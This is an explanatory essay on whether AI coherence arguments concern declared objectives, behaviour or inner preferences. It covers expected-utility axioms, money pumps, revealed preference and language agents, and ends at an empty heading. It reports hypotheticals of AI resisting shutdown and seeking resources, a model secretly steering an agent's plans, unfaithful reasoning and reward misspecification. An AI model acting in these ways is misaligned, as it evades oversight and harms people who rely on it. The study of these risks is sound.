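# Do coherence arguments about AI apply to stated goals or to behaviour?

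## What a coherence argument says and the three things it could be about

In decision theory and AI safety, a coherence argument is an argument that an agent whose choices do not fit the pattern of expected-utility maximization will do worse by its own standards than it could. Expected utility is the average of the values an agent assigns to the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Since the late 2000s, writers on AI have used such arguments to predict how very capable systems will act. They reason that a system that keeps wasting what it values is not very capable, so capable systems should come to act as if they maximized expected utility. It is less clear whether the pattern has to fit the goal a system states, the way it behaves, or whatever inside it produces both, and these three can differ.

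They can easily differ in a composite system, one made of parts that each make decisions. Suppose a company's purchasing department consists of three AI agents that place orders by majority vote. The managers have written the department a charter that ranks three suppliers by safety record, with Brisk first, Ardle second and Corvo third. The first agent goes by price and ranks Ardle over Brisk over Corvo, the second goes by delivery times and ranks Brisk over Corvo over Ardle, and the third goes by defects and ranks Corvo over Ardle over Brisk. In pairwise votes, Ardle beats Brisk, Brisk beats Corvo, and Corvo beats Ardle. Two of those results contradict the charter, and the three together are circular. The philosopher Adam Bales uses the same pattern of votes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) to show how a company board can have circular preferences when none of its directors does.

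A coherence argument about this department could describe its charter or its orders. Which one it describes depends on what "preference" means in the mathematics, so the mathematics comes first.

### Lotteries, four axioms and a money pump

The objects of preference are lotteries. A lottery, in this sense, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each: an order with Ardle might be a 90% chance of parts on Monday and a 10% chance of parts on Friday. A certain outcome is a lottery with one entry. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between lotteries:

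- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries. It prefers one of them or it is indifferent, and "no view" is not an available answer.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C. Then it will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B if the chance of C is high enough.
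- *Independence*: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. The same goes for any other odds short of certainty.

Independence is the least obvious of these. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* supports it with a simple example. A coin toss will send you to one of two countries, and someone adds travel money that you receive only if you go to the first. You like the extra money, so you should prefer the improved coin toss to the original, whatever the second country is.

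The usual argument for obeying the axioms is a money pump, a series of trades, each of which the agent accepts, that leaves it where it began but poorer. Suppose the purchasing department holds a year's contract with Ardle, and a broker offers to swap contracts for $500 per swap. The broker first offers Corvo in place of Ardle. The delivery and defects agents vote yes, and the department pays. The broker then offers Brisk in place of Corvo, which the price and delivery agents support, and Ardle in place of Brisk, which the price and defects agents support. The department now holds its original contract and has $1,500 less. Its votes have not changed, so the broker can repeat the cycle, and after twenty rounds the department has lost $30,000 without being deceived. (Each majority has to think the supplier it prefers is worth at least $500 more. If it doesn't, the broker charges less.) A fee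 on any one trade in the cycle is enough to cause a loss. In the version that opens the summary of Gustafsson (2022), *Money-Pump Arguments*, only the last trade has a fee. A department that voted according to its charter's ranking would have turned down the first offer.

That pump exploits violations of transitivity. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes one that exploits violations of independence, and ordinary people are vulnerable to it. When experimenters offer $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, most subjects take the certain million. When they offer a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, most subjects take the gamble on $5 million. But the second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss, which halves each probability. No utilities fit both answers. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the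 first answer implies that $1 million has more than 0.9 times the utility of $5 million, while the second implies that it has less.

Such a person is given a switch, set to the $1 million option, before a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, they get nothing; if it lands tails, they get whatever the switch is set to. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin then lands tails, they are choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to move the switch back. If it lands heads, they have spent one penny for nothing. Either way, they would have done better to leave the switch alone.

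Money pumps support some axioms better than others. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson gives arguments he finds compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only a weaker result for continuity. Bales illustrates the weakness with an agent that refuses any risk of some outcome C, however small. It will pay the same penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on, which may be odd but is not a guaranteed loss. The other pumps have critics too. Elliott Thornley disputes the one for completeness in *There are no coherence theorems*, and the essay *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that an agent can drop independence without becoming exploitable.

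### What the theorem delivers

What an agent gets for obeying all four axioms is a representation theorem, a proof that numbers can stand in for its preferences. The mathematician Lionel Levine states it for a finite set of outcomes in *Math for AI Safety* (2026). If the preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a function $u$, the utility function, that attaches a number to each outcome $\omega$ in such a way that the agent likes lottery $L$ at least as much as lottery $M$ exactly when

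$$\sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\geq\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega),$$

where $L(\omega)$ is the probability of $\omega$ under $L$. Each side is an expected utility. The numbers have no natural zero and no natural unit, much like temperatures: multiply them all by a positive constant, or add the same amount to each, and the agent's choices come out the same. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known. Later theorems, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list alongside theirs, extend the result to an agent's own degrees of belief.

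The theorem shows that a short list of numbers can replace a long record of consistent choices. With ten possible outcomes there are 45 pairs, so a full record of what the agent would pick from each pair has 45 entries. If the picks are consistent, ten numbers are enough, one for each outcome, because the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher number. With the right gaps between them, the ten numbers also determine every choice between gambles on those outcomes, and there are infinitely many such gambles. A commenter under the post *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments* makes the same point, that utility functions were originally a compact way to describe preferences one already had.

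Consistency rules out almost every way of filling in the 45 entries. Leaving ties aside, there are about 35 trillion ways to fill them in, and only about 3.6 million, roughly one in ten million, put the ten outcomes in an order. But the theorem does not determine which outcomes an agent values, because it favours none of these orders over another, and each outcome comes first in a tenth of them and last in another tenth. The purchasing department could satisfy every axiom while always putting Corvo first, even though its charter puts that supplier last.

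A coherence argument also shows only how an agent's choices can be described, not what the agent is thinking. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as he can. If he succeeds, his spending will look as though he had put a price on a life, say $500,000. He will have funded the projects that save lives for less than that and refused the ones that cost more. Very large projects can be exceptions, because he may not have enough money left for them. Robert may find the thought of such a price repugnant and never have a number in mind, but somebody looking at his choices could still describe them with one.

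### From the theorem to a prediction, and from the prediction to danger

The theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, then the numbers exist. Using it to forecast how AI will behave requires the further premise that advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving systems will clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions, and try to approximate rational economic behaviour. In his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that markets and natural selection put pressure only on irrationalities that a competitor is currently exploiting. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself would consider every possible weakness, and would have a reason to remove each one unless doing so took too many resources. Yudkowsky concludes more cautiously that, by default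 and barring special cases, a sufficiently advanced machine will look to us roughly like an expected-utility maximizer, provided we can't catch it acting on circular preferences.

Bales rebuilds this line of thought as an explicit argument about artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a roughly comparable level. Its premises are that violating any of the axioms exposes an agent to a money pump, that artificial general intelligence will not be open to money pumps, and that knowing a system acts as if it maximized expected utility helps us predict what it will do. He thinks all three are false as they stand. As noted above, there is no proper money pump for continuity. And without some limit on the utilities we may attribute to a system, any behaviour counts as maximizing something, so knowing only that a system maximizes expected utility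 doesn't help us predict its behaviour.

A coherence theorem supports a forecast about AI only with the premise that AI systems will avoid money pumps, and Bales assesses that premise by weighing the benefits of avoiding them against the drawbacks. There is some reason to believe it, since developers will work hard to make their systems competent, competition will weed out the less capable ones, and paying to go in circles is a kind of incompetence. But a pump does harm only if somebody finds it and can exploit it, and people who take advantage of others mostly use lies, threats or better information, which coherent preferences don't protect against. Exact maximization is also computationally infeasible for any agent with a detailed picture of the world. Bales adds that company boards and democracies survive fierce competition even though their voting rules can produce cyclic preferences.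 He still accepts that there is a pressure towards approximate maximization, strongest in situations that a system meets often and where exploitation is a real risk. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that there is a similar pressure, of unknown strength.

The argument needs another premise to get from there to danger. Omohundro's example in the talk is a robot built to play chess. Being switched off would stop it from playing, which is a very poor outcome by its own values, so it will act to prevent that. It will also try to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, because these would help with almost any goal. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) says a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing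 Convergent Instrumental Goals*, find the reasoning intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical.

The chess example depends heavily on the robot's utility going up with every game it wins, with no limit on how many, where or when. Bales calls such a utility function broadly scoped, meaning that it covers long stretches of time and space and is hard to satisfy. He suggests that one might argue that systems with such functions are likely to seek survival and resources. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider present-day tools such as theorem provers and robot vacuums. In so far as these maximize anything, one can often describe them with a utility function that stops at some limit of time or resources, which gives them no reason to keep running past it. A purchasing department could satisfy all four axioms whether it cared only about filling this quarter's orders within budget or about the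 total number of orders it ever placed, but only in the second case would it have much reason to mind being shut down next quarter.

### The charter, the orders, or what lies behind them

Any coherence argument needs a standard for what counts as a loss to the agent. In his talk, Omohundro counts a system as exploited when it loses resources with no compensating benefit "according to its own values". Sources differ on where to look for those values. In his closing summary, Yudkowsky warns against "wantonly giving up things you say you want", but in the same sentence he draws a conclusion about how your behaviour will look. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page from an online encyclopedia project, is only about behaviour. Bales takes a preference to be a disposition to choose and makes no claim about the mental states of AI systems. AI Impacts restricts the arguments to creatures that have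 preferences their own choices might thwart.

There are three candidates, then, and the purchasing department comes out differently on each.

Its *declared objective* is the goal the system states, or that people give it in words. For the department, this is the charter. For a language model, it might be a system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys it) or the model's answer to a question about its values. The charter is a consistent ranking, so a broker could not pump anyone who followed it. Someone might choose this candidate because words are the only thing the managers can read and correct before the department places any orders.

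The *behaviour pattern* is what the system does across situations, including what it would do in situations that have not arisen. If no broker ever calls, the order book may look sensible, but the department would still trade in a circle if one did, so its behaviour pattern is incoherent. The reason to judge coherence by the behaviour pattern is that a money pump works through the trades an agent accepts, whatever the agent has said about them.

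Finally, the argument could be about the department's *inner preferences*, which are whatever inside the system ranks outcomes and produces both its words and its actions. The department has three rankings and a voting rule. The vote combines three consistent rankings into an inconsistent one, which fits Omohundro's remark that irrationality in a collective often comes from conflict between rational parts. Someone might take the argument to be about inner preferences because a loss has to be a loss to something that values what was lost, and neither a charter nor a list of orders values anything.

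## The case for declared objectives

The charter has no effect on the purchasing department's orders, because the department doesn't consult it. The managers could instead have had a language model read the charter before placing each order. Coherence arguments most plausibly apply to declared objectives in a system like the second, because the declared objectives then help produce its actions.

### An agent that reads its goal before it acts

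A system of this kind is called a *language agent*. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) describes it as a large language model joined to files of ordinary sentences, which serve as the agent's observations, beliefs, desires and plans. A conventional program decides which sentences the model reads, when it reads them, and what happens to the model's answers.

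The main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and filled with agents running on GPT-3.5. Each agent starts with a written backstory that covers its job, relationships and goals. As the agent moves around the town, the program adds its observations to a running list called the memory stream. The list soon gets unwieldy, so the model scores the memories for importance and selects those relevant to the agent's current situation. It also writes generalizations about the agent's values and relationships, which are added to the stream. Each day the program gives the model the important memories, and the model writes a plan that it can revise if something unexpected happens. One agent, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking residents for their votes, and by the end of the day the whole town was discussing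 his chances.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the goals of such an agent are the ones written in the file. The program feeds those sentences into the agent's decisions, so anyone can learn the agent's goals by reading the file. Their argument requires only that the agent behave as though it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it really has them.

They contrast this with reinforcement learning, in which designers write a formula for reward and an algorithm adjusts a network until its behaviour scores well. The formula can be wrong, as when Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over instead. Even when the formula is right, training can leave the goal open. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a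 maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It tended to choose the gem, because its training left unclear whether the target was a colour or a shape. With a language agent, the designer can write "put the red bricks on top of the blue ones", or add a sentence explaining that only the shape matters.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quantify how much safer this would be. They start from Joe Carlsmith's estimate, which multiplies four probabilities, all conditional on the arrival of artificial general intelligence: that systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than equally capable ones that do (0.4), that some systems encounter inputs that trigger power-seeking (0.65), that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity (0.4), and that this would be an existential catastrophe (0.95). The product is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini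 divide each 0.4 by ten and halve the 0.65, which lowers the product to about 0.05%. Smaller reductions give 1.9%. These figures illustrate the argument but add no evidence for it, because the philosophers chose the sizes of the reductions to represent phrases like "very substantially".

In Smallville the model already attaches a number to each memory, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the same process could attach probabilities to beliefs and utilities to outcomes. The agent's utility function would then be written in a file. Somebody could read the price it puts on a life and correct it, whereas an observer could only infer the hospital administrator Robert's price from his spending.

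### Why a group has to write its views down

Christian List and Philip Pettit reach a similar position from the study of committees, courts and companies. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that a group that wants consistent views has to form them as a group, because adding up its members' views may not produce them. In their example, three people vote on p, on q, and on "p and q". Even if each person votes consistently, a majority can accept p and a majority can accept q while a majority rejects "p and q".

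Suppose the purchasing department may sign with Ardle only if Ardle can deliver within a week (p) and its parts are safe (q). The agents vote on each condition and on whether Ardle qualifies:

| | Delivers within a week (p) | Parts are safe (q) | Qualifies (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery agent | No | Yes | No |
| Defects agent | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

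Only the last row is inconsistent, because there the department has decided that Ardle meets both conditions and that it doesn't qualify.

List and Pettit prove that a cleverer voting rule won't remove the problem. When the propositions are logically connected in this way, no rule can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of views that the members might hold, so long as each member is consistent
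- always give the group a complete and consistent set of views
- count every member equally
- settle each proposition only by the votes on that proposition, in the same way for all of them

A group therefore has to give something up. It could require more than a simple majority. With k propositions, consistency is guaranteed if the group adopts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject each adopted proposition, so the dissenters together can't make up the whole group. At least one member accepts everything the group has adopted, and that member is consistent. But with three propositions the threshold is more than two-thirds, so a group of three would have to be unanimous. The department would then have no view about Ardle, since the agents aren't unanimous on any of the three questions. The group could also give some members more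 weight than others, but it would lose some of what the rest know.

List and Pettit prefer to drop the last requirement. In one version, which they call the premise-based procedure, the group votes on p and on q and accepts whatever follows. The department would sign with Ardle, although two of its three agents think Ardle doesn't qualify. If it voted only on the conclusion, it would turn Ardle down. The agents' opinions are the same in both cases, so they alone don't determine the department's position. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat some groups as agents in their own right.

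This conflict is also a reason to have a written text. Each of the three agents is consistent, and only the results of their votes conflict. Somebody has to compare those results and overrule one of them, which requires a record of the group's conclusions and a way to amend it. The same is true of the circular votes on Ardle, Brisk and Corvo. A department that let its charter overrule the votes that contradict it would turn the broker down.

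But members can get around a procedure like this. The defects agent believes that Ardle delivers on time and that its parts are unsafe. If the agent votes honestly, the premise-based procedure commits the department to a supplier the agent thinks is dangerous. If it votes "no" on delivery instead, p fails by two votes to one and the department rejects Ardle. The department's record is now consistent, but it contains a judgement about delivery that two of the three agents believe is false. When members vote tactically, a group's record can be coherent even though their preferences still determine what it contains.

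Courts offer a way to test whether a group's statements carry weight independently of its members' views. A majority of judges may support a ruling while only a minority supports one of its stated premises. If later cases gave such premises as much weight as reasoning that most of the judges supported, that would suggest the court has attitudes distinct from those of its judges. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of this kind and finds no discontinuity between group and member attitudes, which counts against List and Pettit's reading of courts.

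### What it takes for a text to be coherent

The axioms have to be translated before they apply to a charter, because a charter doesn't accept or refuse trades. Every comparison between options that the text makes or implies can be written as "X over Y". The charter's rankings are coherent if a single order of the options is consistent with all of these comparisons.

To check whether a written policy contains a cycle, you can cross out any option that has nothing above it, then repeat with the options that remain. If you cross out every option, the order in which you did so is a ranking that fits the text. If you get stuck because every remaining option has another above it, the text contains a cycle. In the department's charter, Brisk goes first, then Ardle, then Corvo. If the managers had instead written down the results of the department's votes, with Ardle over Brisk, Brisk over Corvo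 and Corvo over Ardle, you couldn't cross out anything. You would know that the policy was open to a money pump before the department had placed an order.

A reader can find other faults in the same way. If the charter does not rank a fourth supplier, it is incomplete. If it forbids any risk of a safety recall, it violates continuity, like the agent in Bales's example. Independence is harder to check because it concerns gambles, which few charters rank.

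Most charters consist of rules, though, and rules are harder to check for conflicts than lists. Suppose one rule requires the department to buy from the safest supplier, and another requires it to send urgent orders to the fastest. The rules conflict only when an order is urgent and the safest supplier isn't the fastest, and somebody has to think of that case to notice the conflict in advance. Fifty rules make 1,225 pairs, and each pair may conflict only in circumstances that nobody has considered.

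### Specifications that conflict with themselves

AI companies write constitutions or model specifications for their models and use them in training. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for conflicts within these documents by generating a very large number of cases.

Zhang and colleagues began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had exhibited in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write, for each pair, a user request whose answer couldn't fully satisfy both values. They then added versions in which the user strongly favours one value. In one request, a user about to present to a board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats.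 After filtering, they had more than 410,000 requests.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered requests that each involved two values. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and used it to score all twelve answers on both values. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores for whichever value divided the models more. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of about 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

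Different companies train their models on different texts, so disagreement between models doesn't by itself show that a text is at fault. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the same published specification, and checked their answers against its April 2025 version. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers by majority vote, and an answer failed if the judges found it non-compliant or couldn't tell.

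All five models failed on 1.1% of a random sample of 1,000 requests, and on 5.1% of a sample where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the requests by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, the rate of failure by all five rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end.

The reasoning is that if five quite different answers all break the specification, there may be no answer that keeps to it. Some cases support this. One principle tells models to assume good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information. When a request could come from a legitimate researcher, answering can break the restrictions and refusing can break the principle about intentions. In other cases, the wording is too vague. Two answers about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions took opposite sides, one for social equity and one for the market,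 and the judges found that neither took an objective point of view.

Zhang and colleagues built these requests to be difficult, so the percentages don't show how often the specification breaks down in ordinary use. Even on these requests, all five models passed on 76.1% of the random sample. Five failures also don't prove that a sixth answer would have failed, and that inference is weakest where the models agree with one another. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although one of the specification's principles is that no topic is off limits. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between that principle and the one about factual accuracy, but the refusals could equally come from a shared habit that training on the specification didn't remove.

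On the view that coherence arguments are about declared objectives, the conflicts are flaws in one text. They also show that people can find incoherence in a text, which the view requires. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers use the method to find passages that need rewriting. They also cite He and colleagues (2025), who adapt the rules lawyers use to interpret statutes so that a specification gives clearer answers when its principles conflict.

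### The model that reads the text

Even a better-drafted specification has to be interpreted, and readers interpret it differently. Zhang and colleagues compared their three judges on 5,000 answers, using the same specification. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of the answers, o3 with 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%. Any two judges agreed between 67% and 77% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three together scored 0.42.

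A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and one of the models wrote it. Two judges graded the answer using different but defensible readings of factual accuracy. The o3 judge passed it because everything in it was true, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for leaving out well-established theories.

When a charter doesn't settle how an agent should act, the model interpreting it falls back on its own tendencies, which differ between models. When requests forced a choice between values, Claude models tended to express ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models put more weight on efficiency. A charter with no cycles in its preferences could therefore still leave a good part of an agent's conduct to the model. If the model filled those gaps inconsistently, a broker could exploit the agent even though the charter had passed every check.

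Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a more worrying case, in which the language model reading the agent's goal has goals of its own. They imagine a future model, GPT-10, running an agent whose written goal is to organize a Valentine's Day party. The model's plan might look like a party plan but secretly serve some other end. They reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, or how the agent works, so it has no reason to mislead and wouldn't know how to steer the agent. They add that the model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so any long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could read it. They also suggest that an older, trusted model could check every plan, or that the agent could act only when ten copies of the model recommend the same one.

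The first reply depends on how people built agents in 2023. A model trained as an agent and given a list of its tools at the start of a task has much of the information that this reply assumes it lacks. The point about memory holds up better, but it works only if the incriminating sentence is recognisably incriminating. The checks don't depend on the model's ignorance, but they take time and computing power. A commenter on the version of the paper that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted on the Alignment Forum recalled that Paul Christiano had worried about attacks on the base model in his own scheme for building capable systems out of many calls to a model, and that his proposed defences were expensive. The commenter couldn't find a similar discussion for language agents.

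There is also evidence that the reasons a model writes down aren't always the ones that produced its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added hints to questions, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes gave reasons for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the prompts inside a language agent wouldn't contain such hints, and that GPT-4 didn't make these mistakes when they tried similar prompts on it. But an agent that reads emails and web pages will often come across other people's opinions, whatever its designers put in its prompts.

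They concede more about situations that the author of a goal never imagined. In their example, an agent mining the seabed, out of contact with its owners, finds an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life that the mining harms. The agent might keep mining. They reply that a person might too, and that the agent would at least leave a readable account of its reasons.

### Editing the text

If the declared objective governs a system, editing its wording should change what the system does. Someone who thinks coherence arguments are about behaviour, or about inner preferences, can accept such a change when it happens but has no particular reason to expect it.

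The prediction fails in the purchasing department as it stands, because the managers could move Corvo to the top of the charter and the orders would stay the same. People who study organizations would call the charter's ranking an official goal, and the goals that the orders serve operative goals. In a department where a model reads the charter before each order, moving Corvo to the top should send orders to Corvo. If the view is right, the orders should also change in line with the meaning of the edit. Reversing a ranking should reverse the choices, including rare ones, while rewording a sentence without changing its sense should make no difference. Experiments in which researchers steer a model with its own stated values come close to testing this.

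The converse prediction is that if the text governs conduct, replacing the model while keeping the text should leave the conduct much as it was. Zhang and colleagues' results count against a strong version of this. Their five OpenAI models share a specification, yet the models disagreed strongly on 26,295 requests, even after near-duplicates were removed. This isn't a direct test of language agents, because these models learned from their specification in training, whereas a language agent has the text of its goal available when it plans. But it suggests that the choice of model matters a good deal in hard cases.

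If an agent follows the instructions in its file, anyone who can write the file can direct the agent. Yum argued in 2024 that making AI systems easier to align is likely to make the world less safe overall, because malicious people could direct them more easily. Yum's main example was language agents. Kirk-Giannini replied that he shares many of Yum's concerns, but that his and Goldstein's claim was only about catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system.

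## The case for observed behaviour

A broker can take a purchasing department's money without reading its charter. The agents would accept the same swaps, and lose the same money, if the managers threw the charter away. If the charter instead ranked the suppliers in a circle (A above B, B above C, and C above A) while all three agents ignored it and chose by price, the charter would be incoherent. The broker still couldn't take the department's money through a cycle of swaps.

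The simplest reason to think that coherence arguments are about behaviour is that a money pump takes an agent's resources through the trades it makes, so the fault it exposes is in those trades. The harms people fear from AI also come from what systems do. Omohundro's chess robot would be just as dangerous if it had said it didn't mind being switched off. A system can also do harm with words, by deceiving people or talking them into something stupid, but on this view making a statement is one more thing the system does. The statement counts as evidence alongside the system's other actions, and has no special authority about what it will do next.

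### Reading preferences from purchases

Economists have spent decades working out how to test behaviour for coherence without asking people what they want. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of the consumer on postulates about what people buy. In his account, shoppers who buy one basket of goods when another would have cost less reveal a preference for the one they bought. If they are maximizing utility, they shouldn't reveal the opposite preference on another day.

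That rule compares two baskets at a time and can miss longer circles. In 1967 Sydney Afriat found a condition that covers a whole record of purchases. He called it cyclical consistency, but economists now use a name that Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, trace to Hal Varian: the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Write $x^t$ for the basket that somebody buys on occasion $t$ and $p^t$ for the prices that day, so that $p^t \cdot x^t$ is the amount spent. The buyer reveals a preference for $x^t$ over another basket $x^s$ if

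$$p^t \cdot x^s \;\leq\; p^t \cdot x^t,$$

and a strict preference if $x^s$ would have cost less. The axiom forbids any chain of baskets in which the buyer reveals a preference for each basket over the next and a strict preference for the last over the first.

Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, report Afriat's result that a record of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when a continuous, strictly increasing utility function explains it. A utility function explains the record if each basket the buyer chose has at least as much utility as any other basket the same money would have bought. A utility maximizer satisfies the axiom because a forbidden chain would require some basket to have more utility than itself. Surprisingly, the converse also holds, so a suitable utility function exists for every record without a forbidden chain.

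Suppose the purchasing department buys crates of bearings and crates of seals, and its record for two months looks like this:

| | Price of bearings | Price of seals | Crates bought | Amount spent | Cost of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $2,000 | $1,000 | 4 bearings, 1 seals | $9,000 | $6,000 |
| April | $1,000 | $2,000 | 1 bearings, 4 seals | $9,000 | $6,000 |

In March the department bought the basket with more bearings, although the basket with more seals cost $3,000 less. Any increasing utility function that explains this purchase must assign more utility to the bearings basket than to the seals basket. In April the department bought the seals basket when the bearings basket was $3,000 cheaper, which requires the opposite ranking, so no increasing utility function can explain both purchases.

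You can see the waste without knowing what the parts are for. If the department had bought the same two baskets in the opposite order, it would have had the same parts by the end of April for $12,000 instead of $18,000. A broker could make the $6,000 difference as profit. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) shows this with a similar pair of purchases. The broker starts with a bearings basket, sells it to the department in March for $9,000, and buys a seals basket on the market for $6,000. In April he sells the seals basket to the department for $9,000 and buys back a bearings basket for $6,000, which leaves him with his original stock and $6,000 of the department's money.

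If the department had bought each basket in the month when it was cheap, there would be no contradiction, and Afriat's method would produce a utility function that fits the purchases, even if nobody in the department had ever thought of it. With $b$ crates of bearings and $s$ crates of seals, one such function is the smaller of $2b + s$ and $b + 2s$. In March, $6,000 buys only baskets for which $2b + s$ is at most 6, so no basket the department could afford scores more than 6, and the seals basket scores exactly 6. The same is true of the bearings basket in April, with the two goods swapped.

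### How incoherent is a record?

A buyer who makes one slightly careless purchase fails the axiom just as a reckless buyer does. In 1973 Afriat proposed a measure of how badly a record fails, the critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, you multiply each amount spent by a number $e$ between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the cost of the alternatives. The index is the highest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. With $e$ at 0.9, the department's $9,000 counts as $8,100, which is still more than $6,000, so the contradiction remains. It disappears when the $9,000 counts as $6,000, so the index is 6/9, or about 0.67.

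Polisson and Quah interpret the index, which is 1 for a perfectly consistent record, as a measure of overspending. Whatever well-behaved utility function you attribute to the department, it could have got the same utility for about a third less money in at least one month.

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum measure inconsistency by dividing the money a broker could extract by the total spent. For the department, that is $6,000 out of $18,000, again a third. The two measures can disagree when the waste is uneven. If the bearings basket had cost $8,990 in April, the index would rise to 0.999, because it depends only on the least wasteful choice in the circle. The broker would still make $3,010, a sixth of what the department spent.

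Echenique and colleagues applied their measure to two years of food purchases, from 1991 to 1993, by 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern city. Four in five households violated the axiom at least once, but the amounts were small, typically about 6% of food spending, or $13 a month. Errors in the recorded prices could account for violations of that size. The researchers acknowledge that their test does not readily reject this explanation, so the result doesn't establish that the shoppers were consistent. It does show that researchers can learn a lot about coherence from purchase records. Others have run similar tests on children and on capuchin monkeys, which have no stated goals. Daniel McFadden inferred a highway agency's priorities from its decisions.

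### What the observer has to assume

The test can fail a buyer only because the economist fixes some things in advance. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that, without any restrictions, a constant utility function explains every possible record: the buyer is indifferent between all baskets and might as well have bought any of them. Assuming that the buyer prefers more goods to fewer rules this out. (A weaker assumption, that some slightly different basket is always a little better, has the same effect.)

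The economist also decides what counts as the same good. If the economist treats bearings in March and bearings in April as different goods, the department's two purchases can't conflict. Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour maximizes something relies on this kind of freedom.

It is sometimes reasonable for a shopper's choices to depend on the date. Lanier and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys one unit each of two goods when they cost $1 apiece, and two units of each when they cost $2 apiece. A broker who took the other side of these purchases would lose $2 in the first period and make $4 in the second, finishing $2 ahead. But the shopper may have a good reason to buy more in the second period, such as a holiday. The generalized axiom allows this, because it forbids only pumps in which the broker can trade without losing money in any round. Ruling out every pump amounts to the stricter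 demand that the shopper maximize the total of one unchanging utility function across all periods.

Whether a loss is evidence of incoherence depends partly on what the observer thinks the buyer could sensibly want, which weakens the claim that behaviour is enough by itself. The observer's assumptions are modest for a firm buying bearings, and the observer can state them before seeing the record. They are harder to justify for a system whose wants are unfamiliar.

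Afriat's theorem is also too weak to support a forecast about AI. Its baskets involve no risk, so the utility function ranks purchases but doesn't determine choices between gambles. A buyer could satisfy the generalized axiom and still violate independence, like the people who pay two pennies to move a switch and move it back. Dziewulski and colleagues list further work on testing a record of choices for expected-utility maximization, including cases where the probabilities are the agent's own, but those tests need records of choices under uncertainty.

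### From shoppers to AI systems

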